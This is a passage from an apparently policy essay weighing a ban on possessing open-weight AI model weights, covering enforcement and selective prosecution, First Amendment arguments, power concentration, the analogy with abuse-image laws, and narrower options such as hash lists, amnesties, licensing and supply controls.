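In the example, the government would search 9.99 million devices whose owners did not have the model. Some of the 10,000 who did have it would be licensed researchers, or people who did not know that a program they used was based on a banned model. Many of the others would have obtained it lawfully. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model close to the American frontier, on 27 July 2026. Under the US Constitution, Congress could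 not punish people for having downloaded such a model before a ban, but it could probably punish them for keeping it afterwards.

The ban could also deter the research needed to enforce it. Tang and colleagues could compare 56 models only because developers had made the weights available. Researchers who study how models work or how robust their safeguards are also need the weights. As with CSAM, a defence they could raise only at trial would probably not reassure them.

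Police could not investigate every holder, so police and prosecutors would have to choose whom to pursue. A ban on Chinese models would carry a particular risk that they would unfairly target people with ties to China. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, after complaints that it had cast suspicion on researchers because of such ties. If thousands of people had the same file and prosecutors charged only a few dozen, a defendant would struggle to prove that they had chosen him because of his background or his politics.

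American lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reasons that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly give instructions to a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". If so, the government would have to show that a ban was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, argues that a model's output is not really one person communicating with another, but accepts that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional.

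Rozenshtein's argument is more convincing when applied to most users, who never look at the weights and only want the model to work. It also fits the Third Circuit's test for computer code, under which courts consider how people use the code and what it communicates. A researcher who publishes weights so that colleagues can check her findings has a better claim to be communicating. Even if courts treated weights as speech, preventing a pandemic would surely be a compelling interest. But the government would find it harder to explain why it needed to punish possession when it could restrict supply.

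A ban would also leave powerful models with governments and the companies that could get a licence. *Responsibility follows control* asks whether restrictions would improve safety or mainly concentrate power in the largest AI laboratories. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argues that the way to avoid the dangers of superintelligent AI is to "distribute it widely", according to Gizmodo. Amodei has said that open models only partly address the concentration of power, because running them still takes computing power, Fortune (2026) reports. Both men have commercial interests in the matter, but the concern about concentrated power is reasonable, because a government that decides who may possess the best models could refuse a licence to a critical newspaper or a political opponent.

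### Where the likeness to abuse images fails

Possessing a general-purpose model is usually innocent, whereas possessing an abuse image rarely is. Brookings describes how open weights let developers build their own software around a model for particular tasks, and Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Section 58 can also catch people who have legitimate reasons for possession, but far fewer people need a bomb-making manual for their work than need a general-purpose model.

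There is also no public consensus against people having these models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the letter defending open weights. More than 230 companies and organisations have now signed it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which reviewed policy in the EU, the US, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when developers should release advanced models openly.

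The lack of consensus would make enforcement harder as well as less legitimate. American enforcement against CSAM relies on companies choosing to scan their customers' files. Google and Microsoft signed the letter against restricting open weights, so they may not volunteer to scan for model weights.

The argument from repeated harm also does not apply to a model trained on ordinary data, so a ban would punish many people for a risk that only a few of them would create.

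### Narrower alternatives

Supporters of a ban can answer some of these objections by narrowing it. With a short list of named models and the hashes of their original files, people would know exactly what was illegal, and courts would avoid most arguments about capability. But the list would need constant additions. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A list that left out fine-tuned versions would also miss many copies, but if they were included, prosecutors would need fingerprints to prove that a version came from a listed model.

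An amnesty would give people time to delete the weights before the offence took effect. It is essential for fairness, but it would achieve less than a gun amnesty because a person can surrender one copy of the weights and keep another. The law could help honest people by including a defence for anyone who made a reasonable effort to delete every copy.

Licences could protect research and defensive work. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that in future some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Clear criteria, a deadline for decisions and an appeal to a court would make it harder for officials to favour friends or punish critics.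 Small laboratories and individual researchers would still struggle more than large companies with the fees and paperwork.

The most significant change would be to restrict the supply of model weights without restricting possession. The MONITOR Act, one of the three bills in Congress, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Even this proposal is contentious. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses his company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

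After a model's release, the government could order hosting sites to remove it and cloud companies not to offer it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at this stage, but only at the right chokepoints. SiliconANGLE reports that in 2025 the US Commerce Department considered trade restrictions that would have effectively stopped American companies from using several Chinese laboratories' models without a licence.

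Supply controls would affect a few hundred companies instead of millions of device owners, and officials could enforce them without searching anyone's home. They would not cover copies that people already had, or releases in countries that refused to cooperate. To address foreign releases, MacCarthy proposes an agreement with China, which he thinks has its own reasons to fear biological weapons and loss of control over AI. For existing copies, legislators could require prosecutors to prove that the person intended to use the model for a serious crime, much as Canada does with files for printing guns. Police would then have to wait for evidence of a plan, and supporters of a full ban want to avoid that delay.
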